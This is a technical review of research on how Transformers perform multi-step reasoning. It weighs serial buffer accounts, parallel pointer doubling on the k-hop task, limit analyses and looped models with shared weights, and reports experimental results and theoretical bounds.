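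The tokens were numbers. In every training pair, the difference between the two numbers left a remainder of 0, 1 or 4 when divided by 5, and in the test pairs it left 2 or 3. The model got 100% of the test pairs right, while one that had only learned which tokens tend to go together would have done badly.

In a harder test, Wang and colleagues gave each sequence one token that the model had never seen in training, always placed one step before the answer. In a two-hop problem that token is b, the most revealing choice because layer 1 has to store b and layer 2 has to match it. Accuracy stayed above 82%, compared with about one in six for guessing among the second members of the six pairs. The model can't have learned anything about this b, so its second match has to work for vectors in general, as the kernel condition requires. Wang and colleagues don't explain the remaining errors, up to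 18%, in the text. They may occur because training fits the kernel best in the directions that the familiar tokens occupy.

Wang and colleagues then used the weights of layers 1 and 2 to compute each layer's kernel and match matrix. The match matrix lists the score of every token against every other token after both have gone through the relevant matrices. The kernels and match matrices all had a strong diagonal, which extended to the unseen tokens in layer 2's match matrix. When they recomputed layer 0's attention from position information alone, the pattern hardly changed, so that layer instead joins pairs by the tokens' positions, as the first head of the tree model does.

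They summarized the diagonals with two numbers. The matching score takes a sample of tokens, applies softmax to each row of the match matrix and averages the diagonal. It gives the share of attention that a token would pay to its own stored copy if the copies of all the sampled tokens competed for it, and a perfect matcher scores 1. The kernel score is

n · (sum of the diagonal entries of Ker) / (sum of all entries of Ker),

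with n here the number of rows. A matrix with all entries equal scores 1, while a 400-by-400 identity matrix scores 400. During training, both scores rose at the same time as accuracy, on familiar and unfamiliar tokens alike. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model does use the buffer mechanism.

The names of both numbers are slightly misleading. The kernel score adds up entries with their signs, so large positive and negative off-diagonal entries can cancel and leave the score high. The trained model's kernel also can't be close to the identity matrix, because passing through a 64-dimensional head limits its rank to 64, while the identity matrix has rank 400. Its diagonal can still stand out, which is enough for matching tokens. A narrow head makes unrelated tokens look more alike, with a typical overlap of about 0.125 instead of 0.05, but it also picks up less of what lies in the other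 buffers.

### How far this evidence reaches

The rising scores are only correlated with generalization. Many things change when a network begins to generalize, and a diagonal in the weights could appear alongside the true mechanism without being part of it. Wang and colleagues have a fairly good reply, which is that the scores come from the matrices the proposed circuit would have to use, and that success on an unseen b is hard to explain without some general match.

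Intervening on the trained model would be an even better test. Since W_vo(1) is known, an experimenter could subtract b·W_vo(1) from the final position after layer 1 and add d·W_vo(1), where d begins another pair in the same prompt. The layer-2 head should then attend to d's pair, and the model should answer with d's partner. The October 2024 text describes no such test on the trained model.

A more serious gap concerns the word "own" in the claim that each step has its own storage. Suppose that W_vo(1) were itself close to the identity, as far as a narrow head allows. Layer 1 would then write b in nearly plain form, into the same space that already holds a. The kernel condition for layer 2 could still be true, because with W_vo(1) ≈ I it reduces to

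W_qk(2)·W_vo(0)ᵀ ≈ I,

which is the condition for layer 1. So a diagonal kernel is evidence that the layer-2 head can match the stored b. It is not evidence that the head disregards a, or that a and b are in separate places. Wang and colleagues state the missing premise themselves when they write that the results occupy new buffers if the value-output matrices are random or mutually orthogonal. For the trained model, the thing to measure would be the product W_qk(2)·W_vo(0)ᵀ, which ought to have no diagonal.

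The model's perfect score on familiar tokens suggests that this product is harmless, since a head that responded equally to a and b would split its attention between two pairs. This evidence is indirect, because the output weights might still produce the right answer despite the split. A training experiment by the same group better supports separate storage. Adding random matrices to the weights helped a model learn two hops, but adding identity matrices did not.

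The main analysis also leaves out the trained model's feed-forward networks. An appendix puts them back by passing each token's vector through the relevant networks before computing the match. Wang and colleagues report that the diagonal remains in most cases, including for unseen tokens, which is evidence that the networks don't scramble the stored items beyond recognition. But the appendix processes each item separately, whereas in the model the network receives the sum of all the items at a position. Because a feed-forward network isn't linear, its output for a sum is not the sum of its outputs for each item, and some of the separation between buffers could depend on that difference.

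### A network with weights set by hand

Wang and colleagues also showed that the mechanism can work over longer distances. They built a Transformer with eight layers, did not train it, and chose its weights so that it would make seven hops. Apart from layer 0, which joins the pairs by position, the recipe is short:

- Every value-output matrix W_vo(l) is random.
- The key matrix of every later layer is W_vo(0)ᵀ, so it reads the first member of a pair.
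- The query matrix of layer l is W_vo(l−1)ᵀ, so it reads whatever the layer below wrote. In layer 1 it is the identity, because the query is still plain.
- The output weights read only what the last layer wrote.

With W_qk(l) as the query matrix times the transpose of the key matrix, the kernel of layer 2 becomes

W_vo(1)·W_vo(1)ᵀ·W_vo(0)·W_vo(0)ᵀ.

Each matrix is multiplied by its own transpose, and by the lemma each product acts roughly like the identity. The feed-forward networks have zero weights, so they have no effect.

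Wang and colleagues gave this network a chain whose answer was 8, with the pairs in natural, reverse, and random order, and with irrelevant tokens inserted. It produced 8 every time. This demonstration doesn't measure accuracy, but it shows that seven hops require no component other than attention heads that read and write in the right places.

The construction uses a lot of space. The residual stream and every head have 10,000 dimensions, and a single 10,000-by-10,000 weight matrix has 100 million entries. By the lemma, the same construction at a width of 400 would be unreliable well before the seventh hop. The network also always makes seven hops, so to get the answer to a three-hop question, someone would have to change the output weights to read the third hop's buffer.

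The hand-built network does not show that trained models work the same way. There is no particular reason to expect gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights in training, to produce these weights, and it produces a different solution when the model has fewer layers than the construction needs. When Wang and colleagues gave a model as many hops as layers, it combined steps in parallel. The account of one buffer per hop is meant for models with more layers than hops.

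### Whether a buffer is more than a new address

The hand-built network is also the best evidence for the opposing view, that multi-step reasoning is repeated lookup. Each hop matches two positions that hold the same token and then copies that token's partner. From layer 2 on, every layer uses the same key matrix, and the layers differ only in where the head reads its query and where it writes its result. A defender of repeated lookup can argue that it would take exactly this form in a network that keeps all its old results.

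The group's own writing supports this reading. The October 2024 text treats induction heads as the one-step case of multi-step reasoning. In 2025 the group submitted the work to ICML, a machine-learning conference, as *Towards understanding how transformer perform multi-step reasoning with matching operation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which mentions matching but not storage in its title. A later paper from the group, *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025), calls same-token matching the most essential mechanism in induction heads, explains how it produces a single step, and then says that "multi-step reasoning follows the same principle."

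That sentence is less of a concession than it looks in isolation. The same passage attributes the reasoning ability of Transformers to buffers together with matching by position and by token, so the "principle" that carries over to more steps presumably includes the storage. But the one-hop circuit already uses the same kind of storage. The position of b holds both members of the first pair, and the induction head works only because it can read a there without interference from b. Having separate buffers is therefore not enough to make a circuit more than an induction head.

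The remaining disagreement depends on how an induction head is defined. Under the circuit definition, the head that makes the second hop isn't an induction head, because its query comes from an earlier head rather than from the current token. It would probably fail the behavioural definition too, since it makes c more likely rather than b. Only the loosest definition, which counts any match-and-copy head, covers both hops. That definition is reasonable, and under it Wang and colleagues have described how lookups connect rather than found an alternative to them.

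The addresses still matter for training. A programmer can write an instruction once and use a loop to run it on one address after another. A standard Transformer has no loop inside a forward pass, so training has to find each layer's address separately and fit it to the layer below. Learning the first hop perfectly therefore gives the layer-2 weights no information about where to look for b. The algebra supports this part of the denial of stacking, which is more about how a model learns a chain of lookups than about what the chain does once it exists.

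Addresses of this kind may also explain how layer 3 of the tree model responds to the parent and ignores the goal, in which case the buffer account would be useful to people whose view it appears to oppose. The goal is stored at the final position as G·W_vo(1), and the parent arrives there as A·W_vo(1)·W_vo(2). The extra factor W_vo(2) gives the parent a different address, which a query matrix fitted to the product W_vo(1)·W_vo(2) could pick out. It is unknown whether the trained tree model does this, but a patching experiment that replaced only the parent component could test it.

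## The case that steps are combined in parallel

Both accounts so far follow the last position in the prompt as it collects one result per layer. In those accounts, most other positions play no further part once the first layer has joined the pairs. But a Transformer updates every position in every layer, so the remaining layers could join pairs to each other at those positions. If an earlier position already holds the chain from b to e, the last position can copy all of it in one step. Brinkmann and colleagues' tree model did something similar on long paths, when it merged the chains in its register tokens. The parallel account treats merging as the normal method, so the number of hops can grow exponentially with the number of layers.

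### The k-hop task

The argument is clearest for the k-hop task, which Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) defined in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*. The task applies the induction head's rule k times, with each answer becoming the next query. For a position i in a string,

find¹(i) = the largest j ≤ i for which the token at j−1 equals the token at i,

findᵏ(i) = find¹(findᵏ⁻¹(i)),

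and the answer is the token at position findᵏ(i). If there is no such position, the answer is a blank symbol. Their example is the string baebcabebdea:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | b | a | e | b | c | a | b | e | b | d | e | a |

The query is the a at position 12. The previous a is at position 6, and b follows it at position 7, so one hop gives b. The second hop starts from position 7. The previous b is at position 4, and c follows it at position 5, so two hops give c. A third hop would give a blank, because there is no c before position 5.

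Unlike a list of pairs, this string contains another b, at position 9, where d follows it. If the final position fetched b and then searched the string for the most recent b, it would find the one at position 9 and wrongly return d. To get the second hop right from the final position, a head would need information about which b it had reached. An ordinary induction head at position 7 avoids this problem because the causal mask hides everything after position 7, so the search ends at c. The task therefore favours models in which every position does its own lookup and other positions read the result.

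### Pointer doubling

Once the model has found the one-hop target of every position, it can combine these links by pointer doubling. Position 12 points to position 7, and position 7 points to position 5. If position 12 copies position 7's pointer, it then points to position 5, two hops away. All other positions can do the same in the same layer, so every pointer then covers two hops, and one more layer of copying makes it four. The table shows a simplified version for eight hops, not Sanford and colleagues' exact construction.

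| Layer | What each position does | Hops its pointer covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copies the letter before it | 0 |
| 2 | Finds the last position whose preceding letter equals its own letter, and stores that position's number and letter | 1 |
| 3 | Goes to the position it points to and copies the pointer stored there | 2 |
| 4 | Does the same again | 4 |
| 5 | Does the same again and reads off the letter | 8 |

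The first two layers form an induction circuit. In the next three layers, the heads match position numbers instead of letters. Each position's key contains its own number, so position 12, which holds the number 7, matches only position 7. Like induction heads, these heads match and then copy, but what they copy gets longer with each layer.

One hop per layer would need nine layers for eight hops, against five here. For 1,024 hops the figures are 1,025 and 12.

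### What the theorem assumes

Sanford and colleagues prove that ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers are enough for any k, where the brackets mean rounding down. The Transformer needs only one head per layer, and its width doesn't have to grow with k or the length of the string.

Sanford and colleagues' construction needs only constant width, while Wang and colleagues' hand-built network uses 10,000 dimensions, mainly because the two proofs allow different operations inside a position. Sanford and colleagues let each position transform its contents by any function, which can differ from position to position, and require attention only for moving information between positions. They also let the precision of each number grow with the logarithm of the string's length, so a single number can identify any position. A pointer therefore takes one number, whereas a buffer has to hold a whole embedding. The theorem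 shows that depth isn't the obstacle to long chains, but it doesn't establish how large a real feed-forward network would have to be to do the computation inside each position.

The claim that fewer layers would not be enough rests on an unproved conjecture about networks of computers. Each computer stores a small part of a graph, and the computers exchange messages in rounds. According to the conjecture, they need a number of rounds at least proportional to log N to tell whether N nodes form one large cycle or two cycles of half the size. Sanford and colleagues show that such a network can simulate each layer of a Transformer in a constant number of rounds. A Transformer that solved the k-hop task in far fewer than log k layers would therefore let the network tell the two cases apart faster than the conjecture allows.

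This lower bound applies only when the number of hops grows as a power of the string's length, up to about its square root, and the width times the number of heads grows more slowly than k. The width has to be limited because a position wide enough to hold the entire string could compute the answer by itself. The bound rules out a fixed depth for ever longer chains, but it leaves the constant factor open, so it can't be used to tell whether a given model needs four layers or five.

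*Fast attention mechanisms* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) still describes the lower bound as conditional. It calls the correspondence between Transformers and networks of machines very coarse, since simulating a Transformer on N tokens may take up to N² machines. The paper also proves that a restricted form of attention, which takes less compute, can solve the k-hop task in close to the optimal number of layers. In this form, a position attends only to positions whose keys lie close to its query, and attention only to exact matches is a special case. Pointer doubling makes this result easy to understand, since each of its lookups has a single target.

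Other restrictions require many more layers or intermediate tokens. Sanford and colleagues prove that a recurrent network, which reads the string from left to right and carries a summary forward, needs at least k layers unless its width grows to about N/k⁶. They prove similar bounds for two well-known methods of reducing attention's computation, one in which most positions can't attend to each other directly and one in which the attention matrix has a simplified form. A one-layer Transformer with chain of thought has to write at least k intermediate tokens unless it is very wide. The logarithmic depth therefore depends on many positions working at once and on each being able to reach any earlier position directly.

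### What the trained k-hop models did

To find out whether training leads to such a solution, Sanford and colleagues trained Transformers with two to six layers and between 500,000 and 5 million parameters on strings of 100 tokens from a four-letter alphabet. Each model received a string and a random k from 0 to 16, and had to output the k-hop answer at every position. They tested the models on 100 strings for each k.

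Four layers were enough for up to four hops, five for up to eight and six for all 16. The pattern also held for wider models. A rule of one hop per layer would have limited the six-layer models to five hops, so these results are strong evidence against it as a general limit.

Sanford and colleagues place the threshold at the depth given by their theorem, but the match is slightly loose. By the formula, five layers should be enough for 15 hops, but the trained models' limits of four and eight hops fit simple doubling instead. The limit of the six-layer models is unknown because the test stopped at 16 hops.

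Many of the attention patterns also matched the intermediate positions that pointer doubling would compute, such as find² or find⁴. Like probes, though, attention patterns don't show what a model uses.

Two features of the training probably made the parallel solution easier to find. The models had to answer at every position, so training directly rewarded each position for following its own chain. Training also mixed short and long chains, and the four-hop answer is an intermediate result in computing the eight-hop answer. In the pair task, only the final token's answer counts, and the number of hops is fixed. If models combine steps in parallel there too, these features can't explain it.

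### Four hops in four layers

In an appendix to their October 2024 paper, Wang and colleagues report training a four-layer model on four-hop chains, one hop more than the serial rule allows. The model performed two reasoning operations in parallel within one layer, which let it cover four hops in the three layers left after it had joined the pairs.

Its heads matched token values only in what Wang and colleagues call the 1st layer. Their numbering apparently starts from 0, so this is the layer directly after the pairs are joined. From the next layer on, the heads matched positions.

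Position matching can work as follows on the prompt [a][b][b][c][c][d][d][e] followed by the query a, with positions numbered 1 to 9. Each position starts with a token and a label for its place in the prompt, and a head that copies from a position copies both. The table lists the tokens that four of the positions could hold after each layer.

| After layer | Position 4 | Position 6 | Position 8 | Position 9 (query) |
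|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | b, c | c, d | d, e | a |
| 1 | a, b, c | b, c, d | c, d, e | a, b |
| 2 | a, b, c | a, b, c, d | b, c, d, e | a, b, c |
| 3 | | | | a, b, c, d, e |

In layer 1, the query matches the a at position 2 and copies b, along with labels 1 and 2. Position 4 matches the b at position 2 and copies the same two labels. In layer 2, the query matches position 4 on these shared labels and copies c, along with labels 3 and 4. By then, position 8 has read from position 6 and holds everything from b to e, including labels 3 and 4. In layer 3, the query matches position 8 on labels 3 and 4 and copies e.

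This counts against repeated induction in the strict sense. The claim that every hop uses the same operation fails because it requires a token match at each hop, whereas the later heads attend to a position because it shares a label with the attending position, regardless of the tokens at either one. The claim that each layer makes one hop also fails, because position 8 joins links that the query hasn't reached yet. The model can still be described as doing repeated lookup if all match-and-copy heads count as lookup, but that description no longer predicts what each layer writes or how many hops the model can make.

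The evidence does not fully support the conclusion. Wang and colleagues present the information flow of a single model and give no accuracy for it. It is also hard to tell whether the heads match labels or tokens. When no token occurs in two places in the chain, positions that share a label also share a token, and in the example the query and position 4 share both a and b by the time they match. Changing the copied tokens but not the labels would show which the heads respond to.

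The parallel account still requires storage. Wang and colleagues found that each item in the four-layer model arrived multiplied by a different product of value-output matrices. If each product counts as a separate buffer, L layers provide up to 2ᴸ buffers, because an item can pass through or skip each layer's attention. The parallel account thus needs more buffers than the serial one, and it needs them at many positions.

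### How far the steps can reach

If positions can merge what they hold, how many hops can L layers make? The group took up this question in *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules*, which replaces the Transformer with a few rules about sets. In the 2026 revision, the rules are:

- Each position starts with its own token.
- Information moves only from earlier positions to later ones.
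- In the first layer, the second member of each pair receives the first member.
- In every later layer, a position receives everything held by every earlier position with which it shares a token.
- No position ever loses what it holds.

The limits follow from a short calculation. After the first layer, the position of each pair holds one link of the chain. Two neighbouring stretches of the chain always share a token, so whichever of them comes later in the prompt can absorb the other. The longest stretch therefore at least doubles with each layer, from 1 link to 2, 4 and so on. The query starts with no links and in each layer can add a stretch as long as the longest one from the layer before. After L layers it has made

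1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᴸ⁻² = 2ᴸ⁻¹ − 1

hops. This is the guaranteed reach, whatever the order of the pairs. It is also exactly the largest k for which Sanford and colleagues' formula gives L layers.

A favourable order allows more. If the middle one of three neighbouring stretches comes last in the prompt, it can absorb the stretch before it and the stretch after it in the same layer. The longest stretch then triples, and the query's total becomes

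1 + 3 + 9 + … + 3ᴸ⁻² = (3ᴸ⁻¹ − 1)/2.

Here L includes the layer that joins the pairs, and the chain has to be long enough to use the available reach.

| Layers (L) | One hop per layer (L−1) | Any order of the pairs | Best order of the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 7 | 13 |
| 8 | 7 | 127 | 1,093 |

The accounts agree for two layers and differ by only one or two hops for three. The difference is very large at eight layers, but an experiment on short chains can easily miss it.

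Wang and colleagues' earlier version of the rules also let positions match by their labels. The 2026 revision proves that label matching doesn't change how far forward the query can get, even if every layer can use it. So the four-layer model didn't need to match positions to reach four hops. This slightly weakens the objection to repeated induction, because matching tokens alone would in principle have been enough for the same parallel work. Matching tokens alone would not be enough in the k-hop task, where the same letter keeps recurring.

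The rules idealize the Transformer in two ways. They let a position receive information from all eligible positions at once, although softmax would divide its attention among them. The analysis also assumes that the residual stream is wide enough to keep all this information separate. *Limit Analysis* proves that some Transformer can follow the rules by giving a construction that reserves a long run of coordinates for each token in the vocabulary. By its formula, a three-layer model with a vocabulary of 81 tokens and prompts of length 21 would need about 100,000 dimensions. Trained models need far fewer, but still a considerable number.

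### Three layers in practice

The group tested the limits on models with three layers and one head per layer. As in the earlier experiments, no pair in the test set had occurred in training. Under these limits, such models should be able to learn three hops for any order of the pairs, four hops for some orders and five hops for none.

For three hops, the result depended strongly on width:

| Width of the residual stream | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
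|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on three hops (%) | 9.6 | 11.9 | 72.2 | 99.6 | 99.6 |

The prompts contained ten pairs, and the two narrowest models did no better than guessing among the ten candidates. The widest models solved the task almost perfectly, although it required one more hop than three layers could perform under the serial account.

Three serial hops require four layers. When the group also added a fourth layer to a model of width 128, the model quickly reached nearly 100% accuracy. The group hypothesizes that a narrow model can learn the task if it has enough layers to take the hops one at a time, while a shallower model needs more width. The extra layer also adds parameters, but the difference between 11.9% and nearly 100% is large. The hypothesis also fits the lemma about buffers, under which a position needs more dimensions to hold more items.

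The rules make a more specific prediction for four hops, where the pairs are a→b, b→c, c→d and d→e. A three-layer model can succeed only if some position holds everything from b to e after two layers. Only the position of c→d can do this, and only if it comes after both b→c and d→e. Accuracy should therefore be high when c→d comes after both of those pairs, and low otherwise.

In a model of width 1,024, accuracy was about 90% for the favourable orders and about 20% for the rest. This is the paper's most persuasive result, because serial lookup doesn't explain why the position of the third pair relative to its neighbours should matter so much. Overall accuracy is given as 46.1% in the main text and 35–40% in an appendix. If the pairs are ordered randomly, a third of the prompts are favourable and the two accuracies above imply about 43% overall, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion.

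The rules don't explain the 20% accuracy in the unfavourable cases. The four-hop prompts contained 12 pairs, so a blind guess would be right only about 8% of the time. The model must therefore have some partial information in these cases. With five hops, which should be impossible for three layers under the rules, accuracy was 25.1%, even though the group used five times as much data as for four hops. A two-layer model got 100% on one hop and 8.4% on two.

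The group also removed individual attention links and residual connections from a four-hop model and noted which removals changed a correct answer. For a prompt in a favourable order, the links whose removal changed the answer formed the predicted route. When the group moved the third pair earlier, the pattern became disorganized. These two cases are a useful check that the model relies on the route, but they are too few to show how often it does.

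*Limit Analysis* suggests that favourable orders may also explain why Sanford and colleagues' models kept some accuracy beyond the doubling range. This seems doubtful, because every hop in the k-hop task lands at the same position in the string or an earlier one, so the third link can't come after the second. Also, with only four letters, random guesses are right about a quarter of the time.

### Whether k hops need k layers

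A recent paper claims the opposite of all this. Petersen, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2026), in *What Structural Inductive Bias Helps Transformers Reason Over Knowledge Graphs?*, state as a theorem that a Transformer needs a number of layers proportional to k to work out what is reachable in k hops, "even under global attention". A knowledge graph stores facts as labelled links between entities, and global attention means that every entity can attend to every other. As in the k-hop task, the facts are part of the input. (Facts that a model has memorized in its weights raise a separate question about depth.)

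If the theorem were true as stated, pointer doubling would be impossible for such graphs. The proof sketch starts with entities that each know only their own identity. In one layer of attention, an entity can gather information only from its direct neighbours. Petersen and colleagues conclude that each layer extends an entity's reach by exactly one hop.

The first layer adds only one hop, but how many hops a later layer can add depends on where an entity may attend. Take a chain from A to B, C, D and E. After one layer, A has information about B. After two, it has information about C, which B received in the first layer. If A may attend only to its neighbour B, the third layer brings it information about D. Under global attention, A can attend directly to C, which received information about D and E in the first two layers, so the third layer brings A information about E. The claim that every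 layer adds only one hop therefore assumes that entities attend only to their neighbours, an assumption that fails under global attention.

Petersen and colleagues also appeal to complexity theory. They reduce their problem to graph connectivity (whether a path joins two nodes) and point out that circuits of constant depth can't solve it. But an argument of this type only shows that the number of layers has to grow with k, not whether it grows as log k or as k.

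Sanford and colleagues give a direct counterexample for connectivity. They prove that a Transformer of modest width can identify the connected parts of a graph with a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the parts' diameter, the longest of the shortest paths between two nodes. They attribute this to attention's ability to "rewire" the graph in each layer, whereas a graph neural network has to send messages along the existing edges.

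An entity in a knowledge graph may have many partners, so the model has to store a set of reachable entities for it, instead of the single pointer used in a simple chain. These sets can become large, so doubling needs more width, but depth still doesn't have to grow linearly with the number of steps. The trained model in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* stored such sets.

The linear claim is true if attention is restricted to neighbours, as it is in the model that Petersen and colleagues recommend. Their adjacency mask blocks attention between entities that no fact connects, so information can travel only one link per layer. A linear bound for this model is consistent with a logarithmic bound for ordinary attention.

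The experiments by Petersen and colleagues can't settle the question for ordinary attention either, because they stop at three hops, and the researchers acknowledge that the complexity bound doesn't apply to such short chains. On three-hop questions about films, a three-layer model improved from 12.9% to 85.4% when it received the mask, which is good evidence that the mask helps a model learn. But the model without graph structure got only 39.8% of one-hop questions right, so lack of depth can't be its main problem. In the same comparison, Graphormer used full attention and received the graph's structure as extra input instead of a mask. It reached 93.3% on the three-hop questions, slightly more than the best masked model's 92.6%.

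## Whether storage has to differ from layer to layer

Wang and colleagues hold that each hop writes its result to its own buffer. Their hand-built network proves that this arrangement works, but not that it is necessary. If several hops can share one buffer, layer-specific storage is one of several solutions, and multi-step reasoning is closer to a repeated lookup than the buffer account implies.

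### One buffer for every hop

A small calculation, not taken from any of the papers, shows what goes wrong with a single buffer. Suppose the prompt contains the pairs a→b, b→c and c→d, and the query is a. In each lookup, a head reads the buffer at the final position, attends to the pair whose first member matches the strongest item there, and adds the second member to the same buffer without erasing anything. If two items tie for strongest, the head splits its attention between their pairs.

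The buffer starts with a, and the first lookup turns it into a + b. In the second lookup, a and b match equally well, so the head adds half of b and half of c:

a + b + 0.5b + 0.5c = a + 1.5b + 0.5c.

The model should now answer c, but b is three times as strong. After a third lookup, the buffer holds a + 1.5b + 1.5c, and after a fourth it holds a + 1.5b + 2c + 0.5d, so c becomes the largest term two lookups late. By the same arithmetic, d becomes the largest only after the sixth. Such a network can follow a chain, but at half the speed, and a three-layer model with two lookups would answer b.

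The buffer account cures this with separate storage, in which each layer reads only what the layer below wrote.

Another solution is to erase the old value. When the head attends to b in the pair [a][b], it can read both members, because b's position also holds a copy of a. If that position keeps the two in separate subspaces, a single value-output matrix can copy b unchanged and turn the copy of a into −a. The first lookup then gives a + (b − a) = b, and the second gives b + (c − b) = c. The same matrices work for every hop. The network still needs separate storage for the two members of a pair, but it doesn't need another buffer for each hop. By the lemma about random matrices, interference grows with the number of items at a position, so a network that erases old values could follow longer chains without becoming wider. But it loses its earlier results, so it can't return to them after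 a mistake.

A network could even do without either fix by writing each result more strongly than the last. If layer 1 adds 2b and layer 2 adds 4c, a head with sharp attention will always look up the newest result. The layers then write to the same place at different strengths.

So layer-specific storage isn't necessary in principle. To find out whether trained networks need it, researchers can take away the layer-specific weights.

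### What weight sharing rules out

A looped Transformer applies the same block of layers several times. Each application is an iteration, and the effective depth is the number of layers in the block times the number of iterations. If the block has only one layer, every iteration uses the same matrices.

The simplest loop, which repeats a block with one attention head and no feed-forward network, can't run Wang and colleagues' circuit. If W is the head's value-output matrix and Q is its query-key matrix, the kernel condition requires Q·Wᵀ ≈ I for the first hop, which starts from a in plain form, and W·Q·Wᵀ ≈ I for the second, which starts from b·W. Both can be true only if W ≈ I, meaning the head writes everything in plain form. The results would then share one buffer, and the position of b would hold a + b with no indication of which came first.

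One might hope that repeated multiplication by W would keep the results apart, since b·W² is as different from b·W as two random buffers are. But each new result goes through the head once on its way to the final position, so b arrives as b·W and c as c·W. The powers of a matrix help only if old results move on as new ones arrive. Suppose a second head attends from the final position to itself and in each iteration multiplies whatever is there by a matrix S. If new results always arrive in the same form as the original query, the position holds

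c + b·S + a·S²

after two hops. The newest item is always in the same place, so one query matrix can read it every time. Storage then differs by age instead of by layer.

Practical looped models have several heads and feed-forward networks, and many also receive a label for the current iteration. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026), for example, describes a model that reuses a single block and adds a different learned vector at each step. Such a label could bring back layer-specific storage. Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues prove in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) that one looped layer can imitate any Transformer with R different layers, provided that its activations are bounded. The looped layer runs R times. It contains the heads of all R layers and needs R + 2 extra dimensions and a larger feed-forward network.

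Weight sharing rules out layer-specific weights, but a large enough block can still use a different buffer in each iteration. A looped model's accuracy can show that chains of lookups don't require separate weights for each hop. Researchers have to examine the model's internal activations to learn where it stores its results.

### Accuracy with shared weights

Saunshi and colleagues tested looped models on the k-hop task, which they call p-hop induction. Each string had 256 tokens from a four-letter alphabet and contained a complete chain of 16 or 32 hops. The models had eight heads and a width of 128, and trained on 4 million examples.

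| Model | Effective depth | Accuracy on 16 hops (%) | Accuracy on 32 hops (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six different layers | 6 | 99.9 | 99.6 |
| One layer, applied six times | 6 | 99.9 | 99.5 |
| Two layers, applied three times | 6 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| Three layers, applied twice | 6 | 99.9 | 99.5 |
| One layer, applied once | 1 | 48.9 | 49.0 |
| Two layers, applied once | 2 | 68.8 | 59.4 |
| Three layers, applied once | 3 | 97.2 | 73.0 |

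Guessing would be right at least 25% of the time. A single layer applied six times did as well as six different layers, with about a sixth of the parameters. This is strong evidence that long chains don't require each layer to have its own weights.

It is weaker evidence about the serial account. A model that makes one hop per iteration can't make 32 hops in six iterations, so these models must combine steps in parallel. Pointer doubling suits weight sharing because every layer performs the same operation after the first lookup. Saunshi and colleagues prove that one looped layer with constant width and at most three heads can solve the task at the same depth as Sanford and colleagues' construction with separate layers. Each position needs only its latest pointer, so the new pointer can overwrite the old one.

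Saunshi and colleagues also tried a milder form of sharing in a language model with 24 layers and about a billion parameters. They divided the layers into blocks of four and added a penalty to the training loss that pushed corresponding layers in successive blocks towards the same weights. The cosine similarity between those weights reached about 0.98 or more, compared with very low values for the large matrices in the ordinary model. Perplexity was 7.38 with the penalty and 7.40 without it, and the average score on six sets of maths word problems rose from 29.3 to 36.4. Those problems aren't pure chains, and the four layers within a block could still differ, but a model that depended on 24 unrelated sets of weights would presumably have got worse.

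### One hop per iteration

*Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) has the closest looped counterpart to the pair task. Each prompt lists the edges of a 16-node cycle in shuffled order, then gives a starting node and a number of hops from 1 to 15. The model has to name the node reached after that many hops. It is trained only on the text of the prompt and answer, with no supervision on the intermediate nodes.

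One experiment compared a looped model, which applied a block of four layers eight times, with an ordinary 32-layer model. The looped model had 3.2 million parameters and the ordinary one had 25.7 million. A training run counted as a success if the model reached 80% accuracy on every number of hops.

| Learning rate | Looped model: successful runs | Ordinary model: successful runs |
|---|---|---|
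| 0.001 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 0.0003 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 0.0001 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The gap between the looped and ordinary models is large at the highest learning rate, but most of it disappears at the middle one. The ordinary model can clearly represent a solution, and it also succeeded in two of five runs at the highest rate when its layers 8, 16 and 24 received their own training signal. Sharing weights mainly makes the solution easier to learn. The comparison doesn't fully isolate even that effect, because only the looped model receives iteration labels and starts with some of its output weights at zero.

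Sharing weights across layers plausibly helps because every later hop can reuse the weights that training found for the first. In three runs on cycles of 32 nodes, the ordinary model never got beyond one hop. The looped model reached six hops in one run, one in another and none in the third. *What Makes Looped Transformers Perform Better Than Non-Recursive Ones* (2025) describes a similar pattern, in which models without loops stop improving after learning the simple cases, while looped models go on to learn the complex ones.

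Sesodia and colleagues then trained probes to recover each intermediate node from the position just before the answer. In the looped model, the nodes appeared one after another over the iterations. With eight hops and eight iterations, the model made roughly one hop per iteration. A two-layer block with 16 iterations also made about one hop per iteration in two of three runs and left the spare iterations unused. An eight-layer block with only four iterations made several hops in each. The number of hops per iteration therefore depends on how many iterations are available, rather than being fixed at one.

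By contrast, in the ordinary model shown for four-hop questions, at the learning rate where it usually succeeds, the probes recovered no node beyond the start in the first 25 layers. All three intermediate nodes and the answer first became recoverable between layers 26 and 30. The probes read only one position, so we can't tell from them whether the model made its hops in those layers or had already done part of the work at other positions in the prompt.

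The looped model keeps old nodes for a limited time. After a node's signal peaked, a probe could still recover it at half strength or better for about two more iterations. But when Sesodia and colleagues stopped the loop early and applied the model's own output weights, nodes already passed got no more than 10% of the probability. This was in a single training run. The output weights evidently read the current node from a vector that still contains earlier ones, so the model must distinguish them in some way. It could store nodes by age, with the newest always in the same place, or erase them gradually, so that the newest is the strongest. Either would produce this pattern.

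In a patching experiment, Sesodia and colleagues copied the state near the answer from one prompt into another that had the same cycle but a different starting node. After the second iteration in two runs and the sixth in a third, the model always gave the answer that belonged to the copied state, so its answer does depend on what that state contains.

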